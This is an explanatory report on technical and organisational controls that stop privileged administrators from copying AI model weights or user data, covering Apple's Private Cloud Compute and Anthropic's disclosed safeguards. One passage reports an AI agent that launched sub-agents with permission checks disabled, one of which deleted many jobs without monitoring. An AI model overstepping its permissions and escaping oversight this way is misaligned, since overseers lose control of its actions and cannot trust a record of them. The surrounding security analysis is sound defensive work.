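Shutting down the host may also make the fault disappear. The engineer can try to reproduce it using invented prompts and a dummy model with the real model's structure but random weights. If the fault occurs only with the real weights, the company has to either retire the host without finding the cause or allow a session while the weights are present. In that rare case, the gateway could limit the connection to 1 Mb/s, which is plenty for typed commands. Copying 400 GB at that speed would take 37 days, so a one-hour session could remove at most about 0.1%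 of the weights. The limit would not stop someone from copying a single prompt, so users' requests should go to other hosts.

The records also need independent control. AWS says that programs on its hosts quickly send local events to a central system run by its security team, and that an alert goes out if one of these programs stops. It also monitors the network and the gateways through which operators connect. Separate teams run the access controls and the monitoring, and operators have no shared accounts, so each action can be traced to a named person. A gateway recording is especially useful in a break-glass session because someone with root access to the host cannot switch it off.

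### Slower diagnosis and routine exceptions

AWS admits that in rare cases its operators can't debug a subtle fault on a production host. If the customer asks, the operators work with them to reproduce the problem on separate Nitro hardware reserved for debugging. AWS calls this less convenient but considers it better for customers.

The inconvenience is small for a large inference service, which can drain one host out of a thousand and investigate later. It is greater for training because the GPUs depend on one another. Suppose a company trains a model on 2,048 GPUs and one host stalls. Without a shell, the operators replace the host and restart from the last saved copy of the weights. If the program saves a copy every hour, they lose an average of 30 minutes of work and perhaps another 20 minutes restarting. Fifty minutes on 2,048 GPUs is about 1,700 GPU-hours.

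If the real cause is a software bug, the failure will recur after the job restarts on the new host. Ten such restarts would take more than eight hours, or about 1.2% of a 30-day run. The company could probably accept that, since it is far less than the 11–24% that confidential computing added to training steps in Asad and Grunseid's tests. A fault that appears only when all 2,048 GPUs run together would be worse, because few companies will keep a second cluster of that size for debugging.

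Better diagnostic data can replace many of these sessions. Each host could continuously record how long every training step takes, how many network errors occur and which function each program is waiting in. When the run stalls, operators could use these records, instead of a shell, to find the first host that fell behind. Someone needs to review what each new measurement could reveal, as Amazon requires for changes to the EKS interface.

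A company that allows break-glass access has to keep it rare. Three sessions a month might each get proper attention, but if a bad driver release causes 20 requests a day, approval will become a formality and engineers will soon treat the procedure as the normal way to fix drivers. Nitro avoids this by having no emergency bypass on production hosts, but that approach requires separate hosts for debugging, and a company with only a few dozen may not be able to spare any.

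The company can set a quota, much like Nitro's, on how many hosts may be in maintenance sessions at once. It can also make on-call group membership expire automatically, and Natesan and Leadbeater saw evidence of this arrangement at EKS. After three sessions for the same fault, the team should have to fix the cause or add a narrow operation to the maintenance service.

An inspector should ask for the gateway's list of sessions from the last 90 days and compare it with the approvals and the reinstallation records. If a host returned to service after a session without being reinstalled, it may still contain whatever the engineer left there.

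## Limiting the people who approve and sign software

Once the production image has no login, an administrator who wants the weights has to get a different image accepted. Suppose an approver signs release 13 of the inference image, which is release 12 plus a small program that sends the weights to an outside server. Secure Boot accepts the image, the kernel's policy lets the program run, and a key release service that accepts any recent image with the company's signature sends the decryption key. Every check passes because each one tests only whether an authorised person approved the software. Someone who can edit the key release policy has the same power.

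A company needs somebody to approve and sign software updates, but it can divide this power among several people and make its use visible.

### Keys that nobody can copy

An intruder who copies a signing key from an engineer's laptop can sign software for years without anyone noticing. A hardware security module, such as the one that holds Google's Titan firmware key, prevents such copying. It creates the key internally, signs files on request and never exports the key in readable form.

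The module prevents theft of the signing key but not its misuse. Anyone it accepts as an authorised user can get a malicious file signed, because the module signs the file's hash without any information about what the file does. However, every signature requires access to the device, so the company can count them. If the module records 41 signatures in a quarter and the release team made 40 releases, somebody has to explain the extra signature. The company also needs a backup module in case the main one breaks, and the backup needs the same protection, or an intruder will use it instead.

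### Three signers out of five

Under a three-of-five rule, five people hold signing credentials and a release needs approval from any three of them. Any three dishonest signers can therefore approve a bad release. An urgent repair can go ahead with two signers absent, but not with three. In general, if a release needs k of n signers, k signers must collude to approve a bad release, and n − k + 1 absences stop all releases.

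The table compares several rules. Its last column assumes that each signer has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night, independently of the others.

| Rule | Signers who must collude | Absences that block a repair | Chance of a block that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% |

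For three of five, the chance is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five people are away:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Requiring three of five signers is therefore safer and more reliable than relying on one. Requiring all five protects best against collusion, but nobody could release a repair on 40% of nights.

The same formula applies to dishonesty and stolen credentials. If each signer has a 2% chance per year of taking a bribe or losing their credentials to an intruder, the chance that at least three of the five do so is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single signer. That figure is too optimistic because the risks are not independent. Five signers in one team may have the same manager, use the same model of laptop and attend the same events. Choosing signers from different departments and time zones makes both calculations more realistic.

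A machine can enforce a three-person approval rule by checking for three separate signatures. Software such as Secure Boot accepts a file with one valid signature, so the company may keep a single key in a module that requires three people's smart cards before it signs. Whoever administers the module may be able to reduce the number of cards required to one, so changing that setting needs three approvals too.

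Companies will be tempted to keep a spare signing key that one person can use in an emergency. Anyone who gets hold of it could then approve a release alone, bypassing the requirement for three of five signers. It is better to require three signers to introduce a release but let any one signer withdraw it, after which the key release service stops sending it keys. A malicious signer could then take the AI service offline but would not get the weights.

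### Separating releases from keys

The company can also have one group sign images and another control the key policy. Suppose a release needs three of five signers, and any change to the key policy needs two of three key administrators. If the policy lists exact hashes, the signers of a malicious release still need two key administrators to add its hash. The attack therefore takes five conspirators if nobody belongs to both groups, or four if one of them does.

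The separation fails if either the release signers or the key administrators can act without the other group. If the policy accepts any image with the company's signature, three signers can get the key for a new release without the key administrators' approval. If the key administrators can delete the signature requirement, two of them can approve an unsigned image. The company should therefore build the signature requirement into the key release service's software, where a policy edit can't remove it. Replacing that software should require approval from both groups.

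### Reproducible builds

A signer usually sees only a file name and a 32-byte hash. If three honest signers all rely on a file from the same build machine, an intruder who controls that machine can get all of them to sign a malicious program.

As with a compromised build platform, the remedy is for each signer to compile the reviewed source on a separate machine and sign only if the hash matches. This requires a reproducible build, one that always turns the same source into an identical file. Small details often prevent this. For example, if the compiler inserts the time of the build, two untampered builds a minute apart will have different hashes. Developers have to find and remove every such difference. Matching hashes also won't reveal tampering if every signer uses the same compromised compiler.

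Outsiders need reproducible builds as well. Attestation identifies the file that a server is running, and people can read the source code, but only a matching build shows that the file came from that code. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 projects that use protected execution environments such as Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, interviewed 12 SGX developers, and found that reproducible builds were the exception.

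Model weights are harder to verify than other software. A training run on thousands of GPUs rarely gives exactly the same numbers twice, so a signer has no practical way to rebuild the weight file and compare hashes. Signers have to rely instead on records of the training run and tests of the finished model.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list of releases. The operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or change them without being detected. A common design arranges the entries in a hash tree, like the one dm-verity uses for disk blocks, and the operator signs the top hash.

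Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H, and a device must check that release C is among them. The operator sends it three hashes, one for D, one for the pair A and B, and one for the group E to H. The device combines these with its own hash of C and checks that the result equals the signed top hash. With about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one.

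A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to researchers and the other to a victim. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual defence, in which independent witnesses check that the log has only grown and then countersign its current state. Devices can require those countersignatures. Witnesses also have signing keys, and their misuse is harder to detect because witnesses don't keep a history of what they signed.

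Logs also have administrators. The security consultancy IOActive noted in its *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) that Microsoft's service in principle exposed interfaces for managing the log's computers and their governance, alongside those for ordinary users. IOActive treated this as an informational point about the architecture.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

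Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to answer AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It is the most useful published case here because Apple tries to limit its own power over its servers, including its staff's. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements.

| Requirement | What Apple promises | One measure that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards | Each restart replaces the storage encryption keys, so earlier data becomes unreadable |
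| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits, rather than staff conduct, protect the data | Load balancers and other supporting systems have no key to decrypt requests |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage | Servers have no remote shell or debugger and cannot load additional software |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot pursue one user without attacking the system broadly | A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address |
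| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can verify that the servers run the software they inspected | A public log lists the measurements of all the code |

Apple replaced general-purpose logging with a fixed set of metrics and log entries so that it could operate servers without privileged access. It reviews these metrics and entries before they can leave the machine. The limited maintenance interface uses the same approach.

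When a user makes a request, the device decides which servers can read it:

1. The load balancer returns a list of servers that are likely to be free. It receives no information that identifies the user.
2. The device checks that each server has a certificate for its hardware. Before Apple issues one, several of its teams cross-check the machine, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
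3. The device compares the server's signed software measurements with the releases in the public log.
4. It encrypts the request's key only for servers that pass.

A server running unlisted software therefore can't decrypt the request, whatever its administrator does. The device does the same job as the key release service does for model weights, but it belongs to the person whose data is at risk. But Apple also writes the device's software, so a group that controlled both server and device software releases could weaken the check itself.

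### A bad release in a public log

Devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log. If enough people at Apple agreed to release a version of the server software that copied users' prompts, they would have to log it, but devices would then accept it. The log records what Apple approved, and its entry for a malicious release looks the same as any other.

Apple commits to publishing each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. In the worst case, researchers would get the file on day 90 and might need several more weeks to find the copying code, months after the first prompts were copied. However, the conspirators couldn't remove the log entry, so they would face a lasting risk that somebody would find the code. Non-targetability increases their risk because they couldn't send the bad version to one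 journalist's phone and the approved version to everyone else.

A log does less to protect weights, because a conspirator needs the bad release to run only once.

Inspection of the published files is slow. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that Apple's builds are not reproducible and that the files lack symbols, the names that help a reader follow compiled code. Their tests of the live service found differences from what Apple had published:

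- Apple's documentation says the service checks that each one-time token came from the device's longer-lived credential, but it accepted mismatched ones.
- It accepted some one-time tokens between two and five times.
- It appeared to skip a signature check that is present in the published source code.

None of these problems let an outsider avoid authentication altogether, and the tests supported Apple's claim that answers do not depend on a user's earlier requests. The problems are still a good reason not to treat published source code as proof of what a server does.

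Even a perfect match between source and server would not show that the approved software is harmless. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that approved PCC software has to read the user's request to answer it, so it could also use the request to calculate a training update to the model. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to examine the code, the weights, the configuration and every route by which data could leave the server.

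### Trail of Bits' criticisms and what Apple has published since

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reviewed the design the week Apple announced it, using only Apple's blog post. The review, *PCC*, called the conventional security excellent but raised several objections.

| Objection in 2024 | What Apple has since done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users limited assurance | Added hardware from other vendors for PCC on Google Cloud | Apple still decides which software is acceptable |
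| Outsiders may be unable to analyse custom hardware and undocumented software | Released a security guide, research tools and some source code | Apple has not released all the source, and the chips are still proprietary |
| Nobody outside knows what the permitted logs contain | Released the source of the component that filters them | Researchers have to confirm that the servers run it as published |
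| PCC might one day train models on users' data | Its stated rule limits the use of data to the user's request | Approved software could break the rule |

Apple released most of this material in October 2024. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* lists source code for four components, including the one that checks attestations and the one that enforces transparency on devices. It also reports bounties of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. With the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine. Outsiders have used these tools successfully. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher found a serious flaw, CVE-2026-20685, and received $150,000.

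Apple also publishes quarterly reports from an outside auditor. According to Apple, the reports cover how it provisions, verifies and protects the servers, and the auditor gives no opinion on its AI services. The reports can support a claim that only properly inspected machines join the fleet, but they don't show that a given software release is harmless.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the five requirements stay the same and that Apple devices will still trust only software Apple has approved. The NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google Titan chip are new to PCC. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell generation and adds that Google and Apple built an open-source host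 system for the service so that outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the virtual machines.

Apple uses more than confidential computing to keep Google's administrators out. It counts everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to all of it. Each server keeps the keys that prove its identity in a separate confidential virtual machine that outside input can't reach.

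Two measures guard against tampered or impersonated hardware. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, so a genuine chip in an unlisted server shouldn't qualify. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation must depend on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An intruder who obtained one vendor's attestation key, for example, could forge that vendor's evidence but not the other's.

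This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection about the keys. It does very little about dishonest approvers, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* also argues. If Apple approved a release that copied prompts, both vendors' hardware would still correctly report that the server was running the approved release.

It is unclear how much of this is in force. Apple's announcement described the ledger and the independent roots in the present tense, but also said the service would move gradually towards the complete set of protections during the summer preview. Apple did not say which protections were missing. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) also reported on 8 June that the system was not fully implemented. Apple promised more detail at a conference later that month and in an update to its security guide later in the year.

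ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, dates one expansion of the guide to 7 July. Its list of the guide's topics after a 2026 update includes new pages on software agents, video analysis and speech, but none named for Google Cloud. Apple may still have published relevant details inside another page. Until Apple gives a date for each protection, a customer or inspector should treat the full set as a commitment and ask which parts are already working.

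### Labs that keep their code secret

Apple can publish its server software because it doesn't sell that software. A lab whose inference code contains valuable methods will not want to publish that code, and it can't publish the weights, but it can publish the hashes. The hashes show how often the lab releases software without showing what the software does.

The lab could keep a private log of its software releases, with full entries that only outside auditors can read. Before a release goes into service, the lab would give the auditor its source code, build instructions and finished files. The key release service would withhold the key from any image missing from the log. Outside witnesses would countersign the log's state so that the lab couldn't show different histories to different auditors. Dishonest signers could still get a bad release into service, but they would first have to give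 the auditor a copy.

Google took a less demanding approach for the first version of Private AI Compute, its counterpart to PCC. It relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to let outsiders verify more later. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google now also has a public tamper-proof record of its server software. An auditor's review can therefore be a first step towards a public log, although a lab with secret code may want to stop before that point.

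The auditor's time is the main constraint. NCC Group (2025) spent 85 person-days reviewing one version of Google's system: 21 on its architecture, 20 on its encryption and attestation, and 44 on other components, including the log. A lab that released a new image every week and wanted 50 of them a year reviewed as thoroughly would need about 19 full-time reviewers. In practice, the auditor would have to focus on changes since the previous release and examine a few versions in depth.

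Automated audits may reduce this work. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running the audit tools inside a protected execution environment, which signs the result without revealing the code. A second protected program compiles the same source. In simplified form, with S for the source, C for the build settings and m for the measurement of the finished program, the two certificates contain:

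build: H(S), H(C), m

audit: H(S), H(C), audit rules, result

A customer checks that both certificates contain the same H(S) and the same H(C), and that the running server reports m. The customer then has evidence, without seeing the source code, that the server's program was built from code with that audit result. The build and audit programs must be public, because otherwise the customer would only be trusting different secret software.

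Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes in Python code. Such a tool would probably miss a backdoor that a skilled insider had disguised as ordinary code. The developer can also run many audits and show only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

A human auditor has a similar conflict, because the lab pays the fee and may restrict what the auditor can publish. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* notes that Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access before opening its tools to everyone. A secret lab would have to stop at early access, so the public could not find what the auditor missed. The lab could test the auditor by having someone outside the release team secretly add a harmless but unauthorised change to a test release, then measuring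 how long the auditor takes to report it.

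## Judging how far the controls limit an administrator

A company could install every control described so far and still have one administrator who can copy the weights, perhaps because somebody forgot to change a BMC password. To find such a gap, a reviewer has to start with a particular role and a particular harm, then look for a way someone in that role could cause that harm, because a list of installed products won't show it.

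### A review in five steps

Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether a scheduler administrator can send users' prompts outside the company.

1. State the role and the outcome. "A scheduler administrator obtains users' prompts" is a claim that someone can test, unlike "the cluster is secure".
2. List the powers the role still has. The reviewer exports the account's actual permissions instead of relying on the job description. This administrator can create jobs, edit settings and stop services, and may still have a BMC password from a previous post.
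3. Attempt the prohibited action in an authorised test. With a real administrator's credentials and planted prompts, the reviewer changes the log destination in the job specification, then in a separate settings object, then in the network's address records.
4. Check the record kept off the host. It should show every attempt, including the refused ones, with names and times that match the reviewer's own notes.
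5. Find out who can change the rule. If the scheduler administrator can delete the admission rule that refused the test job, the refusal means very little.

A refused attempt shows only that one route is closed, so the test covers only the routes listed in step two. The staff who watch the alarms should not know when the test will happen, because they may behave differently if they expect it.

In step four, the reviewer should check whether switching off a control also switches off its log. This happened at Anthropic for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's account of the AI company's own disclosures. Classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the log of what they would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic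 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. Because the log was missing, Anthropic later had to reconstruct the record by searching the transcripts it still had. It found no evidence of worrying misuse.

A program may hold the role in step one. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of these agents was monitored, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Verified boot and program restrictions would probably not have prevented the deletion,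 since an agent can delete jobs with approved tools and valid permissions.

### Three designs compared

The table applies the first two steps to the five roles and three outcomes. Its entries are based on how the mechanisms work, not on tests. They assume that each design is correctly configured and the administrator acts alone.

- Design 1 has verified boot alone, with an allowed list limited to software the company has approved.
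- Design 2 adds kernel lockdown and a signed policy that lets only approved programs run.
- Design 3 also puts the model in a confidential virtual machine whose image has no login and accepts only signed settings. A key release service sends the model key only to that image. A release needs three of five signers, and a change to the key policy needs two of three other people.

"Open" means an administrator in that role can cause the outcome with ordinary privileges. "Harder" means the design closes the easiest routes but leaves at least one other. "Blocked" means the administrator would need an accomplice or an unpatched flaw. Unapproved code counts only if it runs with access to the weights or users' data.

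| Role | Outcome | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host root | Copy weights or user data | Open | Harder | Blocked |
| Host root | Run unapproved code | Open | Harder | Blocked |
| Host root | Disable records | Open | Open | Harder |
| Cloud or hypervisor operator | Copy weights or user data | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Cloud or hypervisor operator | Run unapproved code | Open | Open | Blocked |
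| Cloud or hypervisor operator | Disable records | Open | Open | Harder |
| Firmware, BMC or data-centre staff | Copy weights or user data | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Firmware, BMC or data-centre staff | Run unapproved code | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Firmware, BMC or data-centre staff | Disable records | Open | Open | Harder |
| Scheduler or deployment administrator | Copy weights or user data | Open | Harder | Blocked |
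| Scheduler or deployment administrator | Run unapproved code | Open | Harder | Blocked |
| Scheduler or deployment administrator | Disable records | Open | Open | Harder |
| Approver or key administrator | Copy weights or user data | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Approver or key administrator | Run unapproved code | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Approver or key administrator | Disable records | Open | Open | Blocked |

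Under design 2, host root can't bring in a copying program or hide one in the kernel, but can still read the weight file with an approved shell or Python interpreter. Unapproved compiled programs no longer run, but scripts and cached GPU code may still run. Under design 3, the host has only an encrypted weight file and encrypted memory, and an altered image never receives the decryption key. Root can't edit records inside the virtual machine but can cut its network connection.

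Design 2 does not limit a cloud or hypervisor operator, because its restrictions run inside a virtual machine whose memory the operator can read and alter. Under design 3, memory encryption blocks copying and attestation exposes a changed image, but the operator can still cut off the machine's log traffic.

**Firmware, BMC or data-centre staff.** Two cells stay at "harder", but the remaining way around the controls changes. Under the first two designs, these staff can open the firmware menu and turn off Secure Boot. Under design 3, the machine loses its key if they do this, so they need equipment that intercepts traffic between the processor and memory. They can erase the BMC's logs under any design, but design 3 makes a restart harder to hide because the key release service keeps its own record of each key request.

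Under design 2, a **scheduler or deployment administrator** can't start a container full of unsigned programs, but can start an approved program with a different log destination. Design 3 prevents this by requiring signed settings, and a job with the weight store attached gets only an encrypted file. The administrator may still be able to shut down the log server if it runs on the same cluster.

**Approver or key administrator.** The first two designs do not limit someone who can sign a program, approve a configuration without logging, or hand out the decryption key. Under design 3, using a malicious release to get the weights takes five people if the two groups share no members. Approving a configuration without logging takes at least three.

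The kernel and program restrictions change four of the table's fifteen cells, and the additions in design 3 change thirteen. The restrictions are still worth having in design 3 because they also run inside the virtual machine, where they limit what a user can load after exploiting a bug in the inference server to gain root. The table overstates the protection at a company where one person has several roles, or where a senior manager can order several people to cooperate.

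### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 scale describes the attackers that a company's defences can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable such organisations |

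RAND recommends protecting model weights against insiders by keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces they use, and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. At RAND's security levels four and five, the attacker may be a state that can recruit an employee, so a company can't treat insiders and foreign intelligence services as separate problems.

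RAND's levels describe attackers and outcomes, but labs usually disclose lists of controls. Readers have to work out which attackers those controls would stop, and the lab may have left out the details they need.

### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic has published more about controls on access to weights than most AI companies. In May 2025 it activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for the release of its model Claude Opus 4. The security half of the standard is meant to protect the weights against most attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls and gives details of four:

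- Two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.
- Binary allowlisting, together with monitoring software, blocks unapproved programs on Anthropic's devices.
- Outbound bandwidth limits restrict how fast data can leave the environments that contain weights. Anthropic called these controls preliminary.
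- Changes to code that handles weights or security need extra review and signed submissions. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls, including the first three above. According to the report, the allowlisting applies to employee devices. Allowing only approved software on a laptop makes it harder to infect, but doesn't restrict someone who uses that laptop to log in to an inference host as root.

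Four of the other controls mainly stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials: hardware security keys, a rule that only approved devices can log in, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. An administrator who has a valid key and an approved device, and who works from an approved network location, passes all four.

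The controls that could restrict a real administrator are two-party approval, outbound limits, limits on where staff can store weights, separation between networks, and central monitoring. The ten controls Anthropic describes don't include verified boot, kernel lockdown or attested key release. Anthropic may use these, since it has many controls it doesn't describe, but an outsider can't give it credit for them.

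How much Anthropic's two-party rule limits an administrator depends on where Anthropic enforces it. If the weight store requires the second approval, an employee acting alone can't download the weights. But the inference hosts already have the weights in memory, and the rule helps there only if a root session on those hosts also requires a second approval.

### Which insiders Anthropic excludes

The policy Anthropic applied in May 2025 divides insiders into two groups by their access to systems that process weights. A "basic" insider has no permanent or temporary access, while a "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with insiders working under a state's control.

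The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is not based on skill. A newly hired technician who can request one hour on an inference host counts as a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one.

Of the five roles, the definition excludes host root. It also excludes hypervisor operators and data-centre staff, if they count as insiders at all. Anthropic's public promise therefore does not cover the administrator with the most direct route to the weights. A scheduler administrator with no account on the host is a borderline case. An approver who never touches a server might count as a basic insider under the wording, despite being able to release the decryption key.

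Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 protections. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor, but the new version excluded everyone with access to the relevant systems, whether or not a state was involved.

A group can be out of scope and still face controls. For example, two-party approval applies to people who can request access, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Excluding a group means that Anthropic does not claim its defences against that group are strong enough.

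Anthropic kept this position in 2026. In its February Risk Report, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet made. ai.rud.is reports that the August edition has the same exclusions and that Anthropic states in it that no frontier AI developer currently meets that bar. The August edition again lists ten controls, with caveats on six of them redacted, and readers can't tell which six.

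### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In late 2025, an outside critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that such a team, acting on orders from a senior executive at one of the three providers, could get physical access to the machines and probably extract the model weights.

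The critic thought an attempt was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a year. The critic objected that Anthropic had promised protection it couldn't provide.

An Anthropic security executive replied that the ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. A second employee wrote that the policy did not cover the critic's scenario, because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders, a term that could include people at partner companies. He cited the US cybersecurity agency's broad definition of an insider. He added that the company's main concern at that level of AI capability was terrorists working alone or in small groups.

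The critic answered that most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own employees. He had expected 50 to 100 people to be excluded, but estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. The Anthropic employee replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had it. But the policy refers to access to systems that process weights, and he said he did not know why it was worded that way. He offered to argue for a clearer version.

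Under that clarification, only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover a data-centre manager without such access, and Anthropic has to be able to keep that manager out. The employee guessed that such a person would find it quite hard to take the weights but wasn't personally confident of this.

Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, whose design gives operators no way to log in. NCC Group has reviewed the system. It protects well against an operator who has only software access, but less well against an executive who can send people into the building, because the review didn't cover physical security and memory encryption doesn't reliably withstand physical attacks.

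The critic had the better reading of the word "insider", but Anthropic may have been right about how likely an attack was. The February 2026 Risk Report again defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without stating whether a cloud provider's staff can be insiders. A clearer policy would list each group by employer and type of access, and state whether Anthropic claims to protect against that group.

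### How long the weights take to leave

Of the four measures Anthropic described in detail in 2025, outbound bandwidth limits are the one it considered most unusual. They use the size of the weights against the thief. The time a copy takes is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

For the 400 GB model, that is 3.2 trillion bits. The table also includes a smaller copy of the model, a larger model and the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights.

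| What leaves | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB of weights | 37 days | 8.9 hours |
| The same model reduced to 4 bits per weight (100 GB) | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| A 4 TB model | 370 days | 3.7 days |
| The 32-byte decryption key | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

The second row matters because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually makes a model somewhat worse, but cuts the time needed to send it to a quarter.

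Whether a limit is low enough depends on how quickly the security team responds. If the team takes an hour to notice and cut the connection, a thief gets 45 GB at 100 Mbit/s, or 11% of the full file. At 1 Mbit/s, the thief gets 0.45 GB, or about 0.1%. Part of a weight file is probably of little use, so either limit could work with a one-hour response. If nobody looks at the alarm until Monday morning, only the 1 Mbit/s limit could work.

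The limit has to cover the whole environment, because an administrator of 50 hosts could send a different piece of the file from each, and 50 connections at 2 Mbit/s together carry 100 Mbit/s. The thief can also hide the copy in normal traffic. A service that sends users 320 Mbit/s of replies can't have a limit below that, and a thief who used 1% of that bandwidth would finish in under 12 days. It therefore helps to route replies through a gateway that checks they are plausible text, and to put a much lower limit on everything else.

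Bandwidth limits do little to prevent the theft of small items such as users' prompts and the decryption key, and they don't stop a technician from walking out with an unencrypted drive. A network administrator may also be able to raise the limit for an hour, so changing it should require a second person's approval.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even after a serious break-in. The February 2026 Risk Report refers to "multi-terabyte" weights, which makes Anthropic's task easier than in the 400 GB example. But Anthropic has not published the rate, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation.

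### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the strictest public statement about administrators. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, developers be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring for everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The policy also calls for security roughly at RAND's level four.

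These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. For that stage of AI, it plans to research unusually strong security and keep comprehensive records of AI development. It would use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. This would mostly detect misuse, whereas the recommendation also includes restrictions that would prevent it.

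Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), last updated on 19 October, gives target dates. The central records are due by 1 January 2027, and Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a broad programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It recently added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security because it is building its own data centres and running more models directly on physical machines. Where Anthropic owns the building and runs no hypervisor, it can no longer rely on a cloud provider to restrict roles with physical or platform access.

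The security programme has little room for delay. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach the research-automation stage as early as the start of 2027, about six months before the programme is due.

Anthropic has also built small prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, including isolation from other networks, though it did not focus on giving them equally strong physical security. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production.

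A second project checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. During the project, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic (the pieces of text its models read and produce) and caught one harmless error. The check could expose an administrator who swaps in an altered model, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the weights.

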